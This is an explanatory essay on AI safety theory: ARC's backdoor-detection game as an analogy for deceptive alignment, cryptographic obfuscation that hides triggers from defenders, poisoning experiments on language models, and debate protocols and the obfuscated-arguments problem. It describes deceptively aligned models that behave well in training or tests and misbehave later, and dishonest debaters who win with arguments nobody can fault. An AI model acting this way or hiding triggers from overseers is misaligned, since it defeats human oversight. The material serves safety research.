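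Quick answers could also make it easier to choose good statements. ARC went through several drafts of the no-coincidence conjecture before it found one that did not turn out true or false for an irrelevant reason. If an AI system can find such faults within hours, researchers can try many more wordings and drop the bad ones before working on them for months. One commenter on Hilton's forecast imagined a similar change in industry, where a company could test dozens of designs a day when each had previously taken six months. The OpenAI model's counterexample would have been much more useful to ARC at the beginning of the project than at the end.

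If researchers keep revising a statement until an AI system proves it, they may end up with one that is true only because it is too weak to matter. An AI system that has to prove some version of a vague idea could reach such a statement very quickly. People would then need to understand each proof well enough to see why the statement holds, which takes time even when producing the proof takes little effort. ARC's researchers had to study the counterexample to the refuted conjecture before they could say that it was not a loophole.

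Tao worries that pure mathematics may run short of good open problems. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing that AI is mining them "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now attract enough AI effort to exhaust the problem before the original project reaches its full potential. ARC has less reason to regret losing a problem this way, since it wants the answer more than the experience of finding it. It is short of precise statements whose truth or falsity would bear on whether an AI model is safe.

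Christiano expects AI systems to be less helpful in producing these. He warns in *Returning to ARC* that their conceptual research and strategic decisions may remain "slop", optimized to look good in the short term, which would make human attention even scarcer. Snider is more hopeful, and considers it lucky for safety that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world. How much ARC gains from such systems depends on how quickly it can turn its remaining informal ideas into questions they can answer. Since the counterexample, its researchers have put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at solving technical problems.

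## Backdoor detection as a game with provable outcomes

Two years before the OpenAI model refuted ARC's stronger conjecture, ARC had turned its informal worry about deceptive alignment into a mathematical question and answered much of it. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training to get the chance to misbehave later. It might differ from a trustworthy model only on rare inputs, such as signs that training is over. A model with a backdoor is similar, because someone has altered it to misbehave on a secret trigger and otherwise behave as before. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game between an attacker who plants a backdoor and a defender who looks for it, and proves who wins under various conditions.

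Finding a backdoor from a model's weights alone can be infeasible. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant one in a simple kind of model so that no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an ordinary one. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether some patch of pixels forces a ReLU image classifier to output a chosen label, whatever the rest of the image shows. This problem is complete for a complexity class that contains both NP and coNP, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve it for every network. ARC's defender has the easier task of examining a model and one input and deciding whether that input is the trigger. This could be enough in practice, because developers can check inputs as they arrive.

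### The rules

Both players know a class F of functions that turn n bits into a 0 or a 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size. The game then goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. The trigger x* is a random input from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f*, also from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
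4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the full description of the function and can also run it on random inputs from D.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is correct for f, and rejecting is correct for f*. If the attacker's f* breaks the rules in step 3, the defender wins that case automatically.

The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A defender who guesses wins half the time.

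A small example shows why the trigger has to be random. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 for a single 20-bit password and 0 for everything else, and D makes all 1,048,576 strings equally likely. The attacker commits to the function f with password a. The trigger x* almost certainly differs from a, so f outputs 0 on x* and f* has to output 1, which means f* must be the function with password x*. It disagrees with f on just two strings, so it is valid if ε is at least about two in a million.

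The defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input. This catches the backdoor unless x* happened to be the password a, and it raises a false alarm only if a random input equals a. The defender therefore loses about one game in a million.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick a random password a for f, use a as the trigger, and give f* another random password b. Whichever pair the defender received, it would consist of a function with a random password and an unrelated string. The output would almost always be 0, and the defender could do no better than guess. In effect, the attacker would have removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one. The same trick works if the trigger is random but the attacker sees it before choosing f, which is why the rules also fix the order of the moves.

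### A defender with unlimited time

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on ε and the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of F. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The password functions have VC dimension 1, because on any given string some output 1 and others output 0, but none outputs 1 on two different strings. In learning theory, the VC dimension determines roughly how many examples one needs to learn a function from the class. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters.

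Christiano and colleagues proved that if F has VC dimension d, the best achievable confidence is between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, with one half replacing either bound that falls below it. If d is 1,000 and the two functions may disagree on one input in a million, the best defender's win rate is between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent. If they may disagree on one input in 1,000, the defender can hardly do better than guessing.

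The attack that proves the upper limit uses d inputs on which F can produce every pattern of outputs. When ε is about 1/d, the attacker makes these inputs about equally likely, chooses a random pattern for f, and flips the output at x*. The result is another random pattern, so nothing distinguishes f* from f. When ε is smaller, the attacker has to put most of the probability on one more input where no backdoor is possible, so the attack rarely succeeds.

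The defence predicts what the original function would have output on the given input:

1. Run the given function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs. For ε of one in a million, this is 200,000 inputs. Even if the function is f*, there is at least an 80 per cent chance that none of them is an input on which it disagrees with f.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the output on the given input from these examples alone. With d equal to 1,000, the best known general method is wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time if all the examples agree with f.
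3. Repeat with new random inputs and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the vote differs from the function's actual output.

This works because a learner trained on ordinary examples would not reproduce a backdoor that affects so few inputs. But the general prediction method takes exponential time.

### A defender with limited time

Christiano and colleagues call F efficiently defendable if the defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, provided that ε is small enough. They proved that F is efficiently defendable whenever it is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find a close approximation to any function in F from random examples. The defender uses that algorithm in step 2 of the defence above.

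The converse does not always hold. Suppose F consists of 2^n functions whose outputs are set by independent coin tosses and stored in a shared random table that all algorithms can read. Any two of these functions almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* and the defender can accept everything. But no efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples. In a less trivial version, each function has one exception written into its description. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a class of functions that only look random would also work, which would remove the need for the table.

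Decision trees give a more natural example of a defence that does not rely on learning. A decision tree examines one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that the tree reaches after checking k different bits receives one input in 2^k. If a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99 per cent confidence, the defender rejects the given input when the tree checks 17 or more different bits before reaching a leaf.

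Fewer than 1 per cent of random inputs go that deep in f, because 1,000 leaves that each receive at most one input in 131,072 receive less than 1 per cent in total. If x* reached a shallow leaf in both f and f*, many other inputs would reach the same two leaves, and the functions would disagree on all of them, which would break the rules for ε below one in ten billion. So if x* reaches a shallow leaf in f, it must reach a deep one in f*, and the defender checks the depth by running the tree only on x*.

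Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its output. They have few other examples. One obvious extension, which looks for a trigger in a logical formula by checking whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs, fails on a formula that Thomas Read found. That formula has a backdoor on a single input, yet every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. The backdoor becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula. The paper leaves open whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n, are efficiently defendable.

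### Circuits that can hide a trigger

For general circuits of polynomial size, the attacker wins if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold, namely that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is the scrambling technique behind Winer's argument for monitoring training. It conceals which of two equivalent circuits of the same size a scrambled circuit came from, but it may reveal more than the circuit's outputs. A stronger guarantee, virtual black-box obfuscation, would hide everything except the outputs, but *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) notes that cryptographers have proved it impossible in general. For some functions, the code of every program that computes them reveals a fact that nobody could efficiently discover just by running the program. Indistinguishability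 obfuscation is possible under well-studied assumptions, though *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes constructions that rely on it as far from practical.

The attacker also needs a function R whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without a secret key K. From K, the attacker can make a "punctured" key that computes R correctly on every input except x* and gives no useful information about R(x*). Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function. The attack has two steps:

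1. Before the trigger is known, choose K at random and let f be a scrambled circuit that computes R.
2. After seeing x*, write a circuit that uses the punctured key on all other inputs and has the wrong output for x* written into it. Scramble this circuit to get f*.

The proof that the defender cannot tell f from f* uses a third circuit g, which is built like f* but has the right output for x* written in. It computes the same function as f, so the scrambling makes f and g indistinguishable. g and f* differ only in the bit written in for x*, and someone who has only the punctured key cannot tell the right value of that bit from a coin toss, so g and f* are indistinguishable too. A polynomial-time defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing at telling apart f and f*, which disagree on just one of the 2^n inputs.

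The only obstacle is computing time. The VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with n, while ε is 2^(−n), so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The attack would also fail if P = NP, because one-way functions would not exist and polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable, and therefore efficiently defendable.

### From planted backdoors to deceptive models

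In ARC's analogy, f is a trustworthy model, f* is a deceptive one, and D is the training distribution. The trigger is an input that leads the deceptive model to stop cooperating. But nobody plants deceptive alignment on purpose, so training itself has to take the attacker's role. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that this is difficult to model, because an attacker without constraints always wins, while any particular constraint may be unrealistic. The two models really differ in their internal reasoning, for example about whether they are still in training. ARC found this difference hard to formalize and used the random trigger as a much simpler substitute.

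That choice makes the positive result much less useful for alignment. ARC thinks the condition on ε would probably hold, because a model that misbehaved more often would do so during training, and training would correct it. But the defence relies on learning a new model from random examples that probably miss the trigger. A deceptive model's trigger is not random, and a new model trained in a similar way might become deceptive for the same reasons. ARC concludes that its defence seems to exploit this flaw in the analogy. As with the theorem about triangles, ARC still had to judge whether the proven result helped with the problem that motivated it.

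The random trigger does not weaken the negative result, since an attacker who could choose the trigger would be at least as hard to beat. It is less clear whether training would ever produce anything like the attacker's circuit. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce precise cryptographic obfuscation, but much more plausible that it would produce networks that are obscure in a looser sense, as most trained networks already are to the people who study them. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) summarizes the sceptic's case as "SGD is not a cryptographer", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent. The same paper hypothesizes that standard safety training could take over the attacker's role, but this hypothesis does not prove anything about the game.

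Later theory suggests that the result depends on how the attacker inserts the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training installs a rule for recognising triggers, it has in effect learned that rule from the examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training. The attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn. In ARC's game, the attacker writes the function directly without having to learn it, so the theorems are compatible.

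Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the first rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacked models classified about 86 to 94 per cent of new lists correctly, and the defender about 85 to 93 per cent. Under the second rule, which depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, both were correct about 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

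This is encouraging for defence against poisoned data, but it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which developers worried about a deceptive model usually would not have.

### Gathering explanations during training

A defender who knew the attacker's secret key, K, could get around the negative result by computing R on the given input and rejecting if the function's output was different. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024), Hilton concluded that it may be very productive to study a model during training to see when something like a backdoor enters it. Developers can record the whole training process, whereas ARC's defender sees only the finished function.

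Winer goes further than Hilton and treats monitoring as necessary, which is the idea behind the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. His overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes obfuscation as hiding everything about an algorithm except its input-output behaviour, a guarantee that is impossible in general. But the argument against relying on finished weights doesn't need one that strong, since ARC's theorem uses only indistinguishability obfuscation. The theorem rules out a method that works efficiently on every polynomial-size circuit, but it doesn't show that the networks developers actually train can't be analysed.

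Winer expects an explanation built up during training to cover even facts that people don't know. If a model's harmful plan relied on chemistry that no human knew, the explanation would contain that chemistry, and the estimated risk of catastrophe would reflect it. He accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that is inherently honest.

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an older post from the Alignment Research Center, gives a reason to think the extra work might be manageable. If each small change to a model requires only an equally small change to its explanation, a step-by-step search for the explanation should take no longer than the search for the model. The post also describes a case where explanations are larger than what they explain. The rules of the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, fit in perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a pattern in its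 behaviour may require describing an arrangement of 250 cells. One could still find the arrangement with about as much computation as the simulation uses. The post calls the general claim plausible but offers no proof.

The paper also has no theorem yet about a defender who can see the attacker's work. ARC has proposed a version of the game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching training. Other proposed versions would limit the attacker's computing budget, require f to be learned from a dataset, or let the attacker choose any trigger that satisfies a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Each version would replace the random trigger with another assumption that people would have to compare with real training.

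The plan also requires access to training from the beginning. Matolcsi points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* that most of the computation in training a language model probably goes into predicting text, before developers train it for particular tasks. The explanation would have to start there and be general enough to account for behaviour that developers care about only later. If a company were only further training a base model from 2024, ARC would have missed the stage when much of the model's structure formed. Matolcsi thought ARC's position was that this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

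## Debate theorems and the assumptions they rest on

Other researchers have also turned failure stories into mathematics. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a training method called AI safety via debate. One AI gives an answer that is too hard for a person to check, a second AI attacks it, and a human judge decides who won. They hoped that the truth would be easier to defend than a lie, so that AIs trained to win would learn to be honest. Since then, the main theorems about debate have come from outside ARC, mostly from researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

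The judge only has to settle a small part of each dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces through the function, and the second disputes one step, a call to a software library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up.

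The 2018 proposal included a theorem that a judge with very little computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters have unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter, because real AIs don't have it.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

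At OpenAI, Elizabeth Barnes tested debate with people. Irving, who had hired her, described the experiments to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. Barnes found and fixed several ways for the dishonest debater to win, but she got stuck on one. The dishonest debater could give a long, complicated false argument that sounded true, and neither debater knew where the flaw was. The honest debater could say only that there was a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest debater could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

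Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020) and reported that they had no fix. It is a plausible story of how debate could reward lying, which is enough under Christiano's test to reject the simple version of debate.

For an exact example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different large primes. Both debaters know that she is wrong, because a fast test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into 12 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these 12 claims is false. To win, Bob has to identify it, then do the same each time Alice splits the chosen range into 12 smaller ones. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers. If Bob can only guess, he has one chance in 1,728 of choosing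 correctly in all of the first three rounds.

### Debaters who can write everything down

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for debates that an honest AI could win with a realistic amount of computation. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. A problem is a computation, such as a long procedure for checking a legal contract, that queries the oracle, and the right answer is whatever the computation returns.

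In a doubly efficient debate, the honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must run in much less time than the computation itself and consult the oracle only a few times, ideally a fixed number regardless of the computation's length.

The first theorem assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. The theorem covers every problem that a computer can solve in T steps using S units of memory. The honest debater's time is at most proportional to T log T, the judge's time is at most proportional to S log T, and the judge consults the oracle a constant number of times.

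So few questions are enough because each one halves the part of the computation in dispute. Suppose the computation has a million steps. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. Bob has run the same computation, so he knows whether her mistake comes before or after that point. They repeat this for the half he chooses, and after about 20 rounds they disagree over a single step, which the judge can check.

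Under some further assumptions, the paper extends the result to human judgements that vary at random and to problems where the AI has to propose a solution and argue for it. The researchers also formalized the main theorem for random judgements in Lean.

Obfuscation does not work here because Bob can find the flaw by running the computation. But the debaters must be able to write out all their reasoning in steps that people could check. A coding AI, for example, would have to document why every piece of its program works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the checkable version of an argument may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The theorem therefore does not cover the cases where debate would be most useful, when an AI knows something in a way that people cannot follow.

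Two debaters may not always be necessary. The 2023 paper used two because several famous theorems about a single prover fail once a computation can consult an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless gives efficient one-prover protocols for such computations.

### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, goes back to splitting a claim into smaller ones but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. It works as follows:

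1. Alice, the prover, answers the original question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the right answer is yes. Alice's first reward is small and is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer is likely.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely every combination of true and false subclaims is.
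4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's estimates and works out whether the current claim would then be true. If Bob's new estimates disagree with his old probability in the direction Alice named, she gains on average. If they disagree in the opposite direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. When a claim is simple enough for a person to judge, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimates. Alice has to supply the evidence for this claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so she cannot tailor it to what she said earlier.

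Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes grow by a fixed factor in each round, so the human verdict at the end counts most.

In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of the 12 ranges contains a factor and that all 12 are equally likely. This agrees with his view that the number is not prime, so Alice cannot profit from any inconsistency. Bob's probability that any given range contains no factor is then 11/12. If Alice picks a range and says this probability is too low, she gains 1/12 when the range contains no factor and loses 11/12 when it does. She gains 11 times out of 12, so her average gain is zero, and Bob never has to find the factor.

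The main theorem generalizes this. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about R times the share of questions she answers correctly, where R is fixed. Bob's strategy works even if her subclaims are obfuscated, and the theorem bounds the computation he needs relative to hers. An honest Alice can secure an average reward of at least R against any Bob, but only if she knows the right answer to the question and to every subclaim that could come up, and her argument is stable.

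### How much a conclusion depends on each claim

Suppose each subclaim's truth value is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are combined. This must hold for every ε and every claim that might come up in the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with studies of a drug. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that the drug works, and Alice claims that more than half do. Her claim is false only if at least two of those eight studies are wrong. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors among the eight is 0.08, so the chance of two or more is at most 4 per cent, which makes the argument 4-stable.

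Suppose instead that Alice's 600-digit number is prime and she again divides the possible factors into 12 ranges. She knows that all 12 subclaims are true, but one error is enough to reverse the conclusion. If each subclaim has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, the conclusion is wrong 12 per cent of the time. This argument is 12-stable, the worst possible for an argument with 12 subclaims.

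The difference affects how much Bob can gain by lying. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round, and R is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times Alice splits a claim. If ρ = 4, d = 3, and the largest possible reward in the last round is 1, an honest Bob gives Alice 1/256.

- If Bob denies that most of the studies favour the drug, he can say that two of the eight favourable studies are wrong, but not which two. He is then off by 1/4 on each. If the argument has the same form at every level, his error is still at least 1/64 when it reaches the judge. Alice gets 1/64, so lying costs him more than honesty.
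- If he denies that the number is prime, he can say that one of the 12 ranges contains a factor, but not which one. He is off by only 1/12 on each, and by 1/1,728 after three rounds. Alice gets just 1/1,728, so Bob does better by lying.

When Bob lies about the real prime, he gives the same estimates he gives honestly when the number has factors. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it penalizes Alice in both. If the designers instead choose ρ = 12, an honest Alice can always get her reward, but it shrinks to 1/20,736. Getting a useful training signal would then take about as many debates as searching every branch of the argument.

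The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and replaced these conditional probabilities with the separate probability of each subclaim. The original definition had been chosen to match an informal idea, and researchers could correct it because a proof depended on its exact wording.

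### From an objection to a number

Barnes and Christiano objected that a dishonest AI might win with an argument nobody could fault. Since the 2025 theorem, someone who wants to use debate can ask what ρ is for the arguments they care about. The theorem also changes which failure people have to worry about, because if the argument is unstable, an honest AI may go unrewarded, but Bob can still keep a dishonest one from profiting. That failure is safer, though a method that leaves honest AIs unrewarded could still fail Christiano's test by being uncompetitive.

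Nobody can prove that arguments about real plans, programs or experiments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science and law, but not in mathematical proofs. They suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims. But many practical claims resemble the prime example. The 2023 paper motivated its approach with legal contracts, in which a misplaced comma has cost companies millions of dollars. The claim that a contract has no serious error depends on every clause. When the claim is about software, Alice could make her argument more stable by supplying overlapping tests, so that it doesn't depend on any single test.

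The argument must also be stable below the top level. For example, a majority of studies may support a drug, but if each study is sound only when 12 separate steps went right, the argument that each study is sound is as fragile as the argument about the prime.

Even for stable arguments, the guarantee has demanding conditions:

- **Few exceptions.** With ρ = 4 and d = 3, one version of the theorem implies that a trained Alice is right on more than 95 per cent of questions. For this, each of the two conditions may fail on at most one question in 25,600.
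- **Few subclaims at a time.** The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for 12.
- **Finding Bob's strategy.** The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists by a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

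The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so an AI that answers one question in a million wrongly could satisfy it. A deceptive model with a rare trigger might behave this way. ARC's backdoor game addresses that danger directly, but the attacker can win the game under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Experiments on current models may not reveal much about stability. Irving said that models' back-and-forth arguments break down after a few steps, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours. Obfuscation might therefore appear only in stronger systems. A year after the prover-estimator paper first appeared, he said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

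### What else would have to hold

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute sketched how a developer might use debate to argue that a particular AI is safe. Such an argument is called a safety case, a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a given setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a solution to obfuscated arguments is only one of several ingredients. As Benjamin Hilton and colleagues summarize it, developers also need the debate itself, guarantees about exploration and good human input. (Benjamin Hilton worked at the institute and is not ARC's Jacob Hilton.)

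Exploration matters because the theorems describe what happens when both debaters play nearly as well as they can. If a winning strategy never comes up in training, or if a model avoids trying it, the debaters may settle on a worse one.

Human input matters because the theorems treat the oracle's verdict as correct by definition. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of question, an AI can win by giving the answer they mistakenly prefer. Irving compares this with the board game Go, where a model that trains only against a fixed weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to a strong one.

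According to the sketch, debate with all these ingredients would solve outer alignment, meaning that the training signal would reward the behaviour developers want. The sketch describes its own argument as "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) more generally criticises alignment researchers for tending to treat a safety case as a justification that developers write after the system exists. In industries such as aviation, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

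### Yudkowsky and Irving

Researchers disagree about whether results like these bear on the hardest part of alignment. In August 2026 Irving debated this area of research with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Irving had by then left the institute to become chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by suggesting that aligning a superintelligence is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

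Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism are mainly about goals. He and his colleagues argue in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and that these are very likely to be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if anyone builds one with anything like today's understanding or methods.

If a model can have goals other than the reward it is trained on, the debate theorems leave out something essential. They show which answers earn the most reward, but not why a model gives those answers or what it would do once it no longer needed the reward. For example, a deceptively aligned model could argue honestly in every training debate.

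Irving shares much of this worry. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects superintelligence within two to three years, that it may not behave like the weaker models before it, and that the right time to slow down is now. He also said that no current method definitely works at scale for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge.

But he thinks theory can help without proving any system safe. Nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence yet, but researchers can model one mathematically and find out which training methods fail in the model. They can then test the better methods in small experiments and recommend them to AI companies, which he says do hardly any theory themselves. He also expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. On this view, prover-estimator debate would be useful even if it only steered developers away from a method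 that rewards obfuscation.

Irving's case assumes that researchers can discover the important obstacles one at a time and deal with enough of them before superintelligence arrives. Somebody with Yudkowsky's view could accept every theorem about debate and still expect researchers to run out of time, or expect the decisive obstacle to be missing from every model of debate. Besides debate, Resolution is working on learning theory, agent foundations, AI personas and philosophy, and Irving expects only some of these approaches to succeed.

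## What a proof would leave open about a real AI model

If someone defined "mechanistic" in a way that ARC accepted, then proved both the no-coincidence conjecture and the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, developers would know that an algorithm running alongside a network's training can always produce an explanation π. They would also know that an estimator given π can match random sampling, but they still could not tell whether a particular chatbot was safe.

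One reason is that the principle guarantees too little accuracy for rare events. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a trillion, and the estimator gets the computing time of 10,000 runs, the principle allows a typical error of about one in 100 million. That is 10,000 times the probability that developers want to know, so an estimate of zero would be well within the limit. ARC hopes for much greater accuracy on trained networks, but the principle does not require it.

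### Five ingredients

Michael Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes how ARC hopes to use an estimator to make a model safe. Developers would monitor training, record new structure as it appears in the weights, and turn the record into advice for the estimator. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, the estimator would estimate the probability of catastrophe, and developers would train the model until that probability was acceptably small. Winer also counts indirect catastrophes, such as a coup by a successor whose training the model sabotaged.

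The plan needs five ingredients, though Winer calls the fifth optional.

| Ingredient | State in 2026, according to Winer | Would the proofs supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | ARC has some for random networks and still learns important lessons from each new architecture | Yes, if they construct the estimators |
| Tools that find structure during training and turn it into advice | ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example | Yes, if they construct the explaining algorithm |
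| A way to handle real-world inputs | ARC has a series of bounded technical questions but has spent very little time on them | No |
| Something to align to | ARC has spent very little time on this recently | No |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Nobody has a well-defined conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold | No |

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano includes only the first three ingredients in his list of ARC's most ambitious goals. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving these goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete. He is confident that success would greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover, but he does not expect this to be obvious to readers.

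Winer thinks ARC can give academics much of the work on estimators, with one group extending the method for simple networks to transformers and another studying Turing machines. The second ingredient, advice, is harder to share because ARC is still unsure what form it should take. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so a very short program describes it completely. But running that program takes as long as the original training. Winer suggests good advice might combine the short program with a series of others, each longer and faster than the last.

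A language model has no description that short, because its weights also depend on an enormous amount of text that people wrote.

### Facts from outside the network

The principle assumes that the rule for generating inputs is fully specified, as it is for random bits. For a chatbot, developers have only a collection of example prompts. In Winer's simplest version of the problem, the inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve with a known variance but an unknown mean. Developers can estimate the mean from the examples, then calculate the network's average output for that bell curve.

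Suppose that the inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and true mean 0, and that the network outputs 1 for inputs above 3 and 0 otherwise. Its true average output is 0.00135. If developers run the network on 1,000 examples and count the 1s, their typical error is 86 per cent of the true value. If they instead use the same examples to estimate the mean of the inputs and calculate the average output from that, the typical error is about 10 per cent. The improvement depends on knowing the shape of the input distribution, which no theorem about networks can establish. If 1 per cent of the inputs really came from a second bell curve centred on 4, the network would output 1 about six times as often as the calculation predicted.

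Matolcsi saw a deeper version of this problem while working at ARC. At the time, ARC planned to explain every phenomenon in a network. But GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama", and the reason for that is in American history. An explanation of the network can only take as given that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" in the training data, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity.

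If an explanation may take some facts as given, someone has to decide which ones. For example, a model might behave well in every test where the prompt asks it to. An explanation that treated this as another brute fact about the data would not help anyone find out whether the model was only pretending. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that his colleagues often put off their hardest questions until they had dealt with empirical regularities, and that he thought this was where the project was most likely to fail.

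It is harder to say what an explanation must cover when a model uses tools. If an AI solves problems by running Python code and searching the web, the full reason for its success includes facts about Python and the web that are not in its weights. ARC answered that the explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model has. Matolcsi could not reconcile this with ARC's insistence on explaining what really happens, since the model's beliefs explain only why it expects to succeed.

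He also worried about explanations that rely on goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves, and few could explain the supply chain in more detail. An explanation of an AI's actions in a complicated world would also need some steps that rely on competence and goals. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the camera image equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the cameras.

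### How to divide the effort

In 2025 ARC hoped to avoid drawing a sharp line by scoring explanations. An automated search with a limited computing budget would build the explanation piece by piece, starting with whatever was easiest to explain and most important according to the score. The score would have to give no credit for further work on "Obama" but a lot for breaking down "the model behaves well in tests" into "the model wants power" and "behaving well in tests helps it get power", if that was how the model worked.

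Matolcsi did not see how to write such a score. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without ever having connected the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better. A search that rewards such explanations could exhaust its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model does not use, before reaching anything to do with deception. Limiting the search to connections that the model understands would require a definition of "understands". Matolcsi thought the word made no sense for the tiny list-reading networks that ARC was studying.

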